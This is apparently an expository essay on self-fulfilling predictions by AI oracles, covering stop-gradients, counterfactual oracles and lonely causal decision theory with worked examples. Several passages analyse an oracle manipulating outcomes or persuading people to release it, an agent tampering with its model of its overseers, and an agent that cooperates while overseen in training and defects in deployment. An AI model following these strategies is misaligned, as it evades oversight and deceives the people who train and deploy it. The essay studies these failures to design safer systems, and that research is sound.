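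A crowd of forecasters can come close to the same fixed point without a stop-gradient. In one model that Treutlein and Hudson analyse, many traders each submit a forecast, the public reads the weighted average, and every trader receives a proper score. A trader with little weight can hardly move the average, so accuracy is almost the only way to raise its score. Applied to Example A with the Brier score and equal weights, the model gives a forecast of 0.399 for a hundred traders. For two traders it gives 0.30, which makes the chance of the event 0.35. This partly answers the economist in Demski's parable, but not fully, because traders in the model can affect the event only through their forecasts.

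### Which training updates keep the stop-gradient

A developer doesn't normally know f and sees only the outcome. Suppose the oracle announces p, the appeal succeeds (y = 1) or fails (y = 0), and the developer adjusts the oracle using the slope of (p − y)² with respect to p, treating y as a constant. That slope is 2(p − y), and its average over outcomes is 2(p − f(p)), which is the accuracy term. The influence term is missing, even though the developer didn't deliberately remove it, because the slope is computed after the outcome is recorded and doesn't account for how p affected that outcome.

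At a forecast of 0.4, the slope is −1.2 in the 40% of cases where the appeal succeeds and 0.8 in the other 60%, so the average slope is zero. At 0, the forecast that maximises the score, the average slope is −0.4, so training raises the forecast.

Other ways of using the same data bring the score maximiser back:

- A policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning, has the oracle draw its forecasts at random and makes the ones that scored well more likely. Forecasts of 0 lose 0.20 on average and forecasts of 0.4 lose 0.24, so training favours 0.
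- A learned value for each forecast, which reinforcement learners call a Q-function, records those same averages. An oracle that picks the forecast with the best recorded value also picks 0.
- Some newer algorithms estimate the full slope, influence term included, and follow it deliberately.

According to Oesterheld and colleagues, training leads to fixed points if it differentiates the score of each sampled outcome and then averages, but to the score maximiser if it averages first and then differentiates. Averaging the gradient over a batch of outcomes is harmless, and so is training on the average of past losses. If a score has no usable gradient, a developer can adapt decoupled approval so that the published forecast and the scored forecast are separate random draws. The scored forecast then gets no credit for an outcome that the published one caused. An outer search that selects training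 methods by their total score can undo all of these precautions.

Demski found the same divide in Example B. In Example A, though, the conclusion follows from the update formula, not from a guess about parasites inside the network, at least for a predictor whose forecast is the only thing training adjusts. The researchers acknowledge that a large network that has learned its own goals may behave differently on new questions.

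Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a stop-gradient could also arise inside a model trained only on historical data. Such a model may learn how the world works and how to report its beliefs without learning to steer outcomes, because steering can't improve its score on past events. If users later ask it about something its answer will affect, the model has to find an answer that matches what it believes would happen if it gave that answer.

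### Ratifiable choices

They describe this as a game between two parts of the model. A forecaster picks p to maximise S(p, q), and a world model picks q to match f(p). When the two move at the same time, the Nash equilibria are the fixed points. If the forecaster moves first and takes the world model's response into account when choosing p, it is again a score maximiser.

Decision theorists call these equilibria ratifiable. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who has settled on it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, illustrates the idea with a standard puzzle in which Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. An agent who settles on either city has reason to prefer the other. In the paper's version, Death can predict only how likely the agent is to go to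 each city, and the only ratifiable plan is to toss a fair coin.

Suppose a CDT agent is making the forecast in Example A and believes that the chance of success is correlated with its forecast but not caused by it. For example, the donors may know the oracle so well that they guessed its answer yesterday and have already decided. If the agent settles on 0, it expects a chance of 0.2 and would rather announce 0.2. If it settles on 0.2, it expects 0.3 and would rather announce that. The chance it expects equals its forecast only at 0.4. Greaves considers a causal theory in which the agent deliberates until its beliefs stop changing, and this theory gives the same answer.

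The match depends heavily on that belief. When donors respond to the forecast, their response is a causal effect of it, and ordinary CDT recommends 0. So a stop-gradient predictor behaves like a CDT agent that believes its forecast is only correlated with the outcome, which is usually false.

Bell and colleagues studied agents that learn a value for each action in environments that react to the agent's policy, meaning its overall tendencies. They proved that if such an agent explores enough and converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, even where another policy would get more reward. This at first seems to contradict the point about Q-functions, but the outcome in Example A depends on what the donors respond to. If they respond to today's number, the recorded score of each number includes their reaction, and the learner ends at 0. If they respond to the oracle's known habits, an occasional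 experiment with a different number doesn't change the chance. The number that matches that chance then gets the best recorded score, and the only habit that can last is announcing 0.4.

### What the stop-gradient leaves undecided

A stop-gradient predictor still affects the outcomes it predicts. If nobody reads a forecast, the hospital appeal has a 30% chance of succeeding. The stop-gradient predictor's forecast raises this to 40% and the score maximiser's lowers it to 20%, so by this measure they interfere equally. The stop-gradient predictor's advantages are that its forecast is true and that it didn't choose the 40% for any purpose.

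With several fixed points, accuracy doesn't settle what happens. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, with readers deciding from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. They give the chance of a run as

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The slopes there are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64. By the convergence condition, 0.1 and 0.9 attract nearby forecasts and 0.6 repels them. A stop-gradient predictor that starts at 0.55 drifts down until a run is unlikely, and one that starts at 0.65 drifts up until the bank will probably fail. Both forecasts are accurate when they settle. The bank's survival depends on an initial guess that nobody may have thought about.

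A score maximiser does worse here. Under the Brier score, it does best by predicting that a run is certain, which makes the chance 94.6%. Even if it had to choose among fixed points, it would prefer an extreme one, because extreme chances are easier to predict. An arbitrary choice seems better than that, though it could still lead to a run. In the comments on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier post on the score maximiser, one of its authors agreed that a single fixed point is probably safer and that worries about self-fulfilling prophecies apply less to it. Developers could try to use such a predictor only on questions with one acceptable fixed point, but they would need to know a lot about how people react to predictions.

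Sometimes there is no fixed point. One always exists if the chance varies continuously with the forecast, but people often act on thresholds, as Alice's boss does. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, discuss a nearly identical case, in which the event is certain after any forecast up to one half and impossible after any higher one. If each new forecast is set to the chance that the last one produced, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. They show that a wide class of learning methods, including gradient descent on convex losses, still becomes stable on average, however people react. If the predictor picks at random among all the forecasts it has made, no single forecast would have scored noticeably better on the resulting outcomes.

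That is a weaker guarantee than accuracy. In the threshold case, a predictor that always announces the average of past outcomes converges to one half, and the event happens half the time. But announcing each forecast makes the outcome certain, so every forecast of "about 50%" misleads a reader who relies on it.

Treutlein and Hudson prefer a stop-gradient to score maximisation for any oracle that can influence what it predicts. They also warn that the search for a fixed point may itself lead to bad outcomes, and they think the safest oracles would predict only things their answers cannot affect.

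## Counterfactual oracles

A forecast can't affect an event if nobody reads it until the event is over. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, used this idea to develop the counterfactual oracle, a predictor that earns reward only in episodes in which nobody reads its answer. People can read its answers in the other episodes, which aren't scored.

The counterfactual oracle is designed for a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, and release brings the highest possible reward. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its incentive to give the persuasive answer. But if no answer were ever rewarded, the oracle would have no incentive to be accurate either. The design therefore hides a few answers from people at random and rewards the oracle only for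 those.

### The reward and the proof

An episode runs as follows:

1. A user asks about a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random device decides, with some small probability, to hide the answer. This is the erasure event, E.
4. If E does not happen, the developers shut the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then does anyone read the answer.
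5. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits, measures F and pays the reward R = S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.

Let I_E be 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for the whole episode is then

R′ = I_E · R,

and its expected value is the probability of E multiplied by the expected score given E. The device is random, so the oracle's answer can't change the probability of E. In an erased episode nobody has read the answer, so it can't change F either. A proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal on exactly that condition, and the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it.

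Armstrong and O'Rourke build their scoring rules from a strictly convex function g, meaning one whose curve bends upward everywhere:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).

If F has expected value m, the expected score is g(o) + (m − o)g′(o), which is the value at m of the tangent to g at o. The tangent never rises above g, so the expected score is at most g(m), and it equals g(m) only when o = m. Choosing g(o) = o² gives the negated Brier score plus a term in F that the oracle can't influence.

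In Example A, the appeal has a 30% chance if nobody reads the forecast, so the oracle forecasts 0.3. Once the organisers publish that number, the chance becomes 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. The published forecast is therefore 5 points too low, whereas the stop-gradient predictor's forecast of 0.4 matches the chance after publication. But the oracle's forecast moves the chance only 5 points from the original 30%, while the stop-gradient predictor and the score maximiser each move it 10.

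Armstrong and O'Rourke saw the same gap in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, which would earn between 0 and 25 if the forecast stayed hidden. If the network published a forecast, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 with the forecast hidden therefore earned 7.8 when the network published a forecast of 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. A stop-gradient predictor would have settled on a forecast of 10.5 for that company, which would then have earned 10.5.

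### Other versions of the design

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) points out that the design is close to ordinary machine learning. An erasure means that the developers have picked that episode for training. The oracle's answer must have no causal influence on the label, although people may read the question. The oracle keeps learning while in use, so that it can adjust as the world changes. The random draw comes after the oracle has answered, so an oracle that can't predict the draw can't behave one way when it will be scored and another way when people will read its answer.

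Armstrong also worked out a version for a plain sequence predictor, which has no reward to maximise. The predictor sees a record of past observations and its own past predictions, with a marker wherever a prediction was erased. It then predicts the next observation, assuming that its current prediction will be erased. Running the predictor again without that assumption gives an ordinary self-confirming prediction, and the difference between the two predictions indicates how much publication matters. In Example A they would be 0.3 and 0.4.

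*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the oracle's objective as a twin network, a causal diagram that contains two versions of the world. In the actual version, an arrow runs from the oracle's answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer. The counterfactual version has no such arrow. The reward compares the answer with the counterfactual state only, so no path runs from the answer through the actual world to the reward. The oracle can still influence the actual world, but this influence doesn't increase its reward.

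The erasures needn't happen in reality. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that learns a model of the real world and then edits it so that people always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the answer that would be the best prediction in this edited model, which Holtman calls the planning world, and displays it in the real world.

This avoids having to withhold real answers, but the oracle must now predict how people react to a blank screen without ever having observed that reaction. Holtman suggests using past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would. For the hospital appeal, these might be months in which the organisers asked only about staffing. Real erasures are more reliable evidence because they produce the situation the oracle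 has to predict.

### Few scored episodes

Real erasures have to be rare, because each one deprives somebody of an answer. If the hospital runs one appeal a month and the device hides one forecast in a hundred, the oracle gets a label about once every eight years. The labels can also be expensive. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, and the oracle learns something useful only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure.

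One reply is to train the oracle on historical data first and use erasures only to keep it up to date. *Human in the counterfactual loop*, an essay about a related scheme for supervising machines, argues that a capable predictor needs very little direct feedback. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to dropping them without ever having seen one dropped. In the essay's example, the system consults a human on perhaps one decision in 100,000. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, avoid live scoring altogether by training on a fixed dataset.

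Training on historical data is not quite equivalent to training with erasures, though. As Rubi and Johannes note, an erased answer is one that would normally have influenced events. Scoring such answers trains the oracle to predict as if its answer will stay hidden, even when that is very unlikely. An oracle trained only on old records could learn to do this, or it could learn to predict what will happen once people read its answer, because both fit the records equally well.

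A smaller problem is that a learning algorithm could treat the zero reward for published answers as evidence about which answers are good. The developers can avoid this by skipping the training update in episodes where the answer is published.

### Asking again after an erasure

If the device hides an oracle's answer, the people who wanted it will be tempted to ask again, perhaps in different words. If they do, the automatic system scores the hidden answer on an outcome that the second answer has influenced, so the score no longer comes from a world without a forecast.

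Example A shows how much this matters. Suppose that after an erasure the organisers ask again with probability w, and that the oracle gives the same answer, o, which they publish. Ignoring the small chance of a second erasure, the oracle's answer settles where

o = (1 − w) × 0.3 + w × (0.2 + 0.5o).

If the organisers never ask again, o is 0.3. If they ask again half the time, it is 0.33. If they always ask again, it is 0.4, the same as for a stop-gradient predictor, so hiding answers does not prevent a fixed point in that case.

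Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a rule against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The rule is hard to enforce because different questions can have closely related answers. For example, a forecast of the number of donors reveals much of what a forecast of the appeal's success would have.

Another suggestion is to have the oracle assume that all its future answers on the question will be hidden too. Armstrong was wary of this. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, it hides five in a row about once in ten billion tries. The oracle would then base all its answers on a world that almost never occurs, where people might behave very oddly out of frustration. The developers would also have almost no such cases to train on.

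### Other oracles

Even if an oracle is asked a question only once, people may read another oracle's answer to it. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices in a world where its own answer is hidden but the public reads the other's. If either answer isn't a fixed point, the other oracle has an incentive to change its prediction, so the two are in equilibrium only at a fixed point.

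Suppose the donors in Example A follow the average of the forecasts they can see. With two such oracles, each must forecast 0.2 plus half of the other's forecast, which is possible only if both forecast 0.4. That is harmless here, but a bank run can have several fixed points, and two oracles could settle on one where the bank fails. Hiding one company's answers at random doesn't prevent this, because the other company's answers remain public.

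An oracle that predicts a world in which it doesn't exist can still give answers that end at a fixed point. People in that world would still have the question, and might build a new oracle to answer it. The original oracle would then have to predict what the new one says. If the new one also predicts a world without itself, the same reasoning applies to it.

To stop this, oracles must be impossible to build in the imagined world. Rubi and Johannes point out that nobody knows how to train for that. Developers can hide an answer at random and see what happens, but they can't move a random sample of questions to a world where oracles are impossible. Defining an oracle is also hard, since ordinary trading programs and even human forecasters can make self-fulfilling predictions. And the more the imagined world differs from the real one, the less useful its answers become. A world without AI might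 still produce good research on AI safety, but we could learn little from it about policies for delaying AI deployment.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers getting a similar result from a model trained to predict text or other data. Users would describe a world in which people had committed to ignoring the model's output if a random number came up a certain way, and ask the model to continue from there. This works only if the model treats the number as truly random, which a description alone can't guarantee. The imagined world should also contain no powerful AI systems, because models that simulate one another bring back the old problems.

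Rubi and Johannes make a more modest proposal, which is to imagine a simple replacement for the oracle that always gives some fixed forecast. People in the imagined world then have a forecast to read, and the oracle predicts how they react to it. This stays close to the real world and gives a single answer, but the answer depends on the replacement, so the oracle must not influence which replacement is chosen.

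The table applies these suppositions to Example A.

| What happens in the world the oracle predicts | Oracle's answer | Chance once people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads any forecast | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| After an erasure, people ask again half the time | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| After an erasure, people always ask again | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| People read a second counterfactual oracle | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| People read a replacement that always says 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.425 |

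### An oracle that cares about later questions

Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof assumes that the oracle cares only about its reward in the present episode. Shutting the oracle down at the end of an episode doesn't guarantee this. Most of the oracle's answers are published, and an oracle with longer-term goals could use those answers to bring about easier questions later.

Example B shows that random erasure gives little protection against such an oracle. Suppose the device hides each answer independently with probability 1%, the training system counts losses only on hidden answers, and the oracle minimises its total loss over both questions. The stock answer to the subquestion adds 0.20 to the loss if the device hides it, so the expected increase is 0.002. It lowers the loss on the forecast of the human's choice by 0.49 if the human reads the subanswer and the device hides the forecast, so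 the expected reduction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.49, or about 0.005. The oracle therefore still gives the stock answer, because erasure makes both the increase and the reduction about a hundred times smaller without changing which is larger.

Hiding both answers together would fix this case. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share one erasure event, with a reward of I_E times the sum of the scores. The human then hasn't read the subanswer whenever the forecast of their choice counts toward the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by giving a stock subanswer. But this protects only questions that share an erasure, so the oracle could still use today's published answers to influence next week's questions.

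An oracle with per-question myopia has no such motive if it considers only what its answers cause. It could still go wrong if it treats its own answer as evidence of what copies of itself will do.

### Counterfactual and consequence-blind

An oracle is counterfactual if its answer describes a world that it doesn't influence, and consequence-blind if it chooses its answer without considering any of that answer's effects. The two kinds of oracle can still give the same answer.

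Rubi and Johannes compare a counterfactual oracle to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still pick an answer that will impress their friends. Similarly, an oracle could describe a world in which nobody reads its answer while choosing the answer for its effect on real readers. This is easiest when several answers would score about equally well. In a long written answer, for example, the oracle may have a lot of freedom over wording.

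A consequence-blind oracle, by contrast, can describe the real world. Its world model may include a machine that will publish a forecast and donors who will react, without identifying that machine as the oracle itself. The oracle must then predict the machine's forecast. If it models the machine in full detail, that model will contain another model of the machine, and so on, and the oracle may end up at an arbitrary fixed point, as a stop-gradient predictor can.

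Rubi and Johannes conclude that predicting a counterfactual makes an oracle safer only to the extent that it makes the oracle consequence-blind. Erasure training rewards an oracle for predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, but the oracle may still know that people will probably read it. An oracle that wrongly believed nobody would read its answer would be safer, because it would see no opportunity to influence anyone. This would be much harder to achieve, because developers would have to remove every fact from which the oracle could work out its situation, perhaps even the fact that machines can make predictions.

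### A forecast for a world the reader is not in

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions even when the oracle answers them perfectly. These questions assume that no one will read the answer, which is false once someone does. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer then "describes the wrong world".

The objection is correct about Example A. The organisers read 0.3, but by then the chance is 0.35. If they know how donors respond, they can work this out, but they have to keep the correction private. Publishing 0.35 would raise the chance to 0.375, and publishing further corrections would only lead them back to the fixed point.

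How much the error matters depends on the purpose of the question. Someone who only wants to know which option is best may not need exact numbers. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, publishing a forecast for every company would raise every profit by 30%, so the most profitable company would stay the most profitable. In other cases publication could change the ranking, and a reader can't always tell whether it would.

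For warnings, it is often right to ask what would happen if no one read the prediction. Holtman notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. If a hospital learns that its appeal will probably fail without further effort, it can make that effort. A fixed-point forecast already accounts for that effort, so it gives only the risk that remains after the warning, and the hospital may not learn how much it needed the effort.

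The objection is most serious for ordinary forecasts that people intend to rely on, because those need to be true after publication. Heitzig accepts that the oracle will influence its readers and proposes that it report a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule. A counterfactual oracle gives up accuracy after publication, and in return its question has a single answer that the oracle's influence can't change.

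### Hiding answers from an amplified overseer

In iterated amplification, the model's answer to the main question is already hidden in the way Dai requires, because the human writes the label without seeing that answer. However, the human does see the model's subanswers.

To apply the counterfactual design fully, the training system would have to hide from the human every subanswer that the model in training gives, whenever it scores the model on a label that those subanswers would influence. In Example B, this means hiding the analysis of the risks whenever the system scores the model on the human's choice of transit system. If the human saw even some of the subanswers, the model could use them to make the human more predictable. If the human has helpers who also consult the model, the system must hide the model's answers from them too.

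But those subanswers are the help that the human is supposed to get. Without them, the human has to choose between the two designs alone, and training would approach a model that imitates an unaided human instead of M = Amp(M). The human might even just write "I don't know", and the model would get a good score for predicting that.

Some of the lost help can be replaced. *Human in the counterfactual loop* points out that people who are consulted rarely can take much longer over each judgement, and that a group can take the place of one person. The human could also consult colleagues or reference works that don't depend on the model. But none of these substitutes would improve as the model became more capable, and that improvement was the reason for using the model as a helper.

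Using a frozen snapshot as the helper keeps more of the benefit, because the developers don't need to hide its answers from the human. But the same problem returns once they refresh the snapshot, and hiding the new snapshot's answers would stop the process from improving beyond the first round.

A model with per-question myopia would give the honest subanswer in Example B without any of this hiding. If the model lacks it, the developers can protect the labels only by removing the help. To keep the help, they would need a model that can predict what an assisted human will do while ignoring its own influence on that human.

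## Lonely causal decision theory

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, and Hubinger proposed a decision rule of this kind, lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). An LCDT agent follows causal decision theory but treats its choice as having no effect on anyone else's choices or on its own later ones. It can know in detail how people respond to its answers, but it leaves those responses out when it decides what to answer.

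Shimi and Hubinger mainly wanted to prevent deception, but nobody has defined it precisely enough to train against, and a system cleverer than its overseers could probably find the gaps in a rough definition. They therefore looked for a broader restriction that rules out deception along with some harmless behaviour. Deceiving people is useful to an agent because it changes what they do, so an agent that gives such changes no weight has no reason to deceive.

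### The algorithm

LCDT needs a causal diagram that labels every agent's choices as decision nodes, including the LCDT agent's own later choices. The agent then decides as follows:

1. It finds every path of arrows that leads from its present decision to another decision node.
2. It cuts the last arrow on each path, which is the one that enters the other decision node.
3. It fills the gap using a prior over its own decisions, meaning a fixed set of probabilities for what it will do. It works out how the other agent would respond to each of its possible acts and averages the responses, weighted by the prior.
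4. It chooses the option with the best expected effects in the edited diagram, as CDT would.

In symbols, suppose that a human's decision h depends on the agent's decision d and on other facts x. If the prior gives probability π(d′) to each possible act d′, the agent replaces P(h | d, x) with

Σ π(d′) P(h | d′, x),

where the sum runs over every d′. The act d that the agent is considering doesn't appear in this expression, so it can't change the result.

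The agent cuts only arrows on paths that start from its own decision. Other people still influence one another in the diagram, so it can model a negotiation or a market. It also makes the cuts only at the moment of decision. Its learned model of the world keeps all the arrows, and it can go on learning how people react to what it does. (The edited diagram may contradict itself, for instance if the agent's act removes an option that another person is still supposed to have.)

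### The benchmark problems

Shimi and Hubinger tried LCDT on a set of small decision problems. Some test whether the agent is still useful, and others give it an incentive to behave badly. In the simple imitation task, which CDT handles well, the agent's choice doesn't affect any other agent's choice. LCDT therefore has no causal links to cut and, like CDT, picks the action the human is more likely to take.

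Iterated imitation adds an incentive to get early rounds wrong on purpose. The agent imitates a human over several rounds, and in every round except the last it knows what the human will do. In the last round, the human copies the agent if the agent got all the earlier rounds wrong, and otherwise acts at random. In a made-up example, three early rounds are worth 1 point each and the last round is worth 10.

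| Policy | Early rounds | Last round (expected) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human in every early round | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Fail every early round on purpose | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A CDT agent fails the early rounds on purpose. With k early rounds and a last round worth V, this raises its expected score whenever V is more than 2k. An LCDT agent cuts the arrows from each early answer to the final human and to its own later answers, so it sees the same chance of a match in the last round whatever it does now. It takes the point in each early round and expects 8 in total, and raising V wouldn't change its behaviour.

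In another problem, the agent must give the answer that HCH would give. Its decision has no effect on HCH, so CDT and LCDT again agree. They differ once the agent can modify itself. The diagram then gains an earlier node, where the agent can choose the algorithm it will run later and alter the simulated humans in its model of HCH. A CDT agent rewrites those humans to always give the same answer, which makes them easy to match. An LCDT agent expects no gain from this, because every arrow out of the self-modification node leads into a decision, either its own later one or a simulated human's, and LCDT cuts all such arrows.

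The agent also expects to lose nothing by modifying itself. Shimi and Hubinger expect an indifferent agent to do whatever takes the least effort, which here means leaving itself alone. But a small gain elsewhere could lead it to modify itself. Joe Collman, another alignment researcher, suggested in the comments that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes its later self will give the same answers regardless. Hubinger accepted this but replied that the agent would do the same in training, where developers could see and correct it.

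Collman had a more serious worry about imitating HCH. The benchmark supplies a ready-made model of HCH, but a real agent would have to run the simulation and decide how to allocate its computing power. Some parts of a simulated crowd of humans would presumably count as agents. An LCDT agent would assume that it couldn't change the final answer through those parts, so it might manage the simulation badly. Hubinger agreed that this was a concern. LCDT would favour ways of predicting HCH that create no agents internally, which he thought could be safer, but these may be too inefficient to be practical.

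### Defecting in training

In the last benchmark, an agent that would like to misbehave has to decide when. It passes through N training nodes and then M deployment nodes. At each one it can cooperate or defect, but it can't tell which node it is at and forgets the earlier ones. In training, an overseer checks each action. Defecting earns 1 point and ends the run, while cooperating earns nothing and leads to the next node. In deployment, there is no overseer and defecting earns 4 points. An agent that cooperates at every node gets 0.

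With one node of each kind, suppose the agent defects with probability p wherever it is. It gets 1 point if it defects in training and 4 if it cooperates there and then defects in deployment, so its expected score is

p + 4(1 − p)p = 5p − 4p².

The best value of p is 5/8, which gives about 1.56 points. Always defecting gives 1 and always cooperating gives 0.

That is the best policy for an agent that commits to one in advance. A CDT agent choosing at each node can reach the same policy if it takes its behaviour at the other node as given and weights each node by how often it gets there. Defecting in training gains 1 − 4p over continuing. Defecting in deployment gains 4, but the agent gets there with probability 1 − p, so the weighted gain is 4(1 − p). The two gains add up to 5 − 8p, which is zero at p = 5/8.

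The post gives the figure as 1/3, which it attributes to most analyses of the problem. That is the correct answer for the absent-minded driver, the classic puzzle on which the benchmark is based, but not for the pay-offs stated here. In that puzzle, the driver can't tell two motorway exits apart and gets 0 for taking the first, 4 for taking the second and 1 for missing both. If the driver takes each exit reached with probability p, the expected pay-off is 1 + 2p − 3p², which is highest at p = 1/3.

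The post also allows that the probability of defecting might approach 1 when deployment nodes greatly outnumber training nodes. For the best policy chosen in advance, it falls instead. If c is the probability of cooperating at each node, the expected score is

1 + 3cᴺ − 4cᴺ⁺ᴹ.

With one training node and ten deployment nodes, this is highest when the agent defects about 24% of the time. An agent that gets through training will have ten chances to collect the 4 points, so it can be patient. The argument still holds after these corrections, because it depends only on a CDT agent sometimes cooperating in training so that it can defect later.

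An LCDT agent always defects. In training, its action affects the result only through the overseer, whose decision it treats as fixed, so cooperating and defecting look equally good. In deployment, defecting is better. Since the agent doesn't know whether it is in training or deployment, the chance that it is in deployment makes defecting the better choice. It therefore defects at the first training node, which ends the run with a score of 1.

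Shimi and Hubinger want this result. The agent has bad aims under either decision theory, but under LCDT the developers find out before they deploy it. In the comments, Hubinger described the goal as an agent that defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training, so that developers can adjust it until it behaves well and then trust the behavior they observe. How to adjust it is a separate problem, which Shimi said he didn't know how to solve.

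The result looks stronger than it is because the agent in the benchmark can't tell training from deployment. If it could, it would still defect in deployment but would be indifferent in training, where it might happen to cooperate. Collman made the related point that an LCDT agent wouldn't try to hide its behaviour but has no incentive to reveal it. Removing the motive to hide a fault is valuable but doesn't guarantee that the fault will show.

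### Variants that did worse

Shimi and Hubinger had planned to propose a family of myopic decision theories but kept only LCDT because the others failed more of the problems.

LCDT[N] is a family of decision theories ranging from LCDT to CDT. The agent cuts a path only after the path has passed through N other decisions, so LCDT[0] is LCDT, and with no limit on N the rule becomes CDT. Allowing paths through even one other decision brings back most of the bad behaviour. An LCDT[1] agent fails on purpose in iterated imitation and no longer always defects in training. It also modifies itself in every problem that allows self-modification except simple imitation.

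Symmetric CDT cuts the links between all decision nodes, including those between other people's decisions. An agent using it acts as though everyone else followed LCDT too. Its model of HCH is therefore wrong, because HCH depends on people influencing one another.

The two Nash variants assume that other agents will do whatever leaves the LCDT agent worst off. These agents can react to its choice in Nash CDT but not in Nash LCDT. Nash LCDT is indifferent in several of the problems, including the one where it could tamper with its model of HCH, so it is unclear what it would do. It is also doubtful that such a paranoid agent would be much use, and Nash CDT is even more paranoid.

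### How much the prior matters

Nobody has said exactly where the prior over the agent's own decisions should come from. Shimi and Hubinger thought this tolerable because the prior doesn't affect what LCDT does in their benchmarks. They say the prior can matter only when the agent can influence some later node by a path with no other agent on it, and another agent that comes after its decision also influences that node.

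Example A meets both conditions. The oracle's forecast affects its score directly, because the scoring rule compares the forecast with the outcome, and the donors affect the same score by deciding whether to give. LCDT cuts the arrow from the forecast to the donors and has them respond to the prior instead. If m is the mean of the prior over the oracle's answers, the chance of success in the edited diagram is 0.2 + 0.5m. The oracle can't change this number, so a proper scoring rule makes it announce

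0.2 + 0.5m.

Only the mean matters here, because the donors' response is a straight line. The answer varies a good deal with the prior.

| Prior over the oracle's own answers | Forecast | Chance once people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to announce 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Certain to stay silent | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.45 | 0.425 |
| Certain to announce 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Repeatedly reset to the last answer | 0.40 in the limit | 0.40 |

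(The second row assumes that silence is one of the oracle's options, in which case the donors behave as if nobody had made a forecast.)

A score maximiser would announce 0, but the LCDT oracle does not do so in any of these cases, so LCDT has removed the incentive to manipulate the outcome. This does not guarantee that the forecast is accurate. With the uniform prior, the oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle that imagines being replaced by a simple predictor that always forecasts 0.5. The prior plays the same role as that replacement, and whoever sets it influences both the forecast and the appeal.

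One natural choice is to update the prior to match the oracle's actual answers. Starting from a uniform prior, the oracle announces 0.45. If the developers reset the prior to that answer, it announces 0.425 next, then 0.4125, and so on toward 0.4. This is the stop-gradient procedure from earlier, in which each new forecast is the chance that the last one produced. Resetting the prior doesn't give the oracle a way to steer, because LCDT ignores any effect the oracle has on its own later answers.

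An LCDT oracle with an up-to-date prior therefore has the same trouble with multiple fixed points as a stop-gradient predictor. In the bank-run case, a uniform prior gives a first forecast of about 0.49, and repeated resets lower the forecast toward 0.1. If the prior had started at 0.7, the resets would have raised the forecast toward 0.9.

With a fixed prior, LCDT at least gives an answer where no fixed point exists. Suppose the oracle forecasts the probability of Alice's promotion, which her boss will grant only if the forecast is below one half. A uniform prior makes the oracle announce 0.5, so Alice has no chance of promotion. The forecast is badly wrong, although the oracle didn't choose it in order to prevent the promotion.

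The result in Example B doesn't depend on the prior. The model's subanswer affects its loss on the subquestion directly and its loss on the choice of transit system only through the human. LCDT cuts the arrow to the human, so the expected loss on the choice is the same for both subanswers under any prior. The model therefore compares only the losses on the subquestion, 0.10 and 0.30, and gives the honest answer, even if its goal is to minimise the total loss over both questions.

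By the time the model forecasts the human's choice, it has already given its subanswer. The arrow from that subanswer to the human doesn't start from the model's current decision, so LCDT leaves it in place. The model can take full account of what the human read, and it forecasts 50/50. It can therefore predict an assisted human without anyone having to hide the assistance, which wasn't possible with random erasure.

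### Plans that run through the prior

The prior can also make long-term plans worthwhile to the agent again. The post describes an agent that starts building a paperclip factory because its prior makes it likely that its later self will continue the work. The agent doesn't expect to influence its later self's decision. But its present decision affects the physical factory without acting through another agent, and a half-built factory makes the later work more productive.

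The researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that designers have to choose the agent's prior about its own future actions. If the agent expects to do nothing after the present step, it has no reason to begin a plan that takes several steps. If it expects to keep deciding much as it does now, it can begin such a plan and rely on itself to continue. Byrnes worried that the first prior would also stop the agent from thinking a problem through, since thinking takes several steps too. Shimi agreed that this was a difficulty for an agent meant to solve problems directly, but less of one for an agent that only simulates others.

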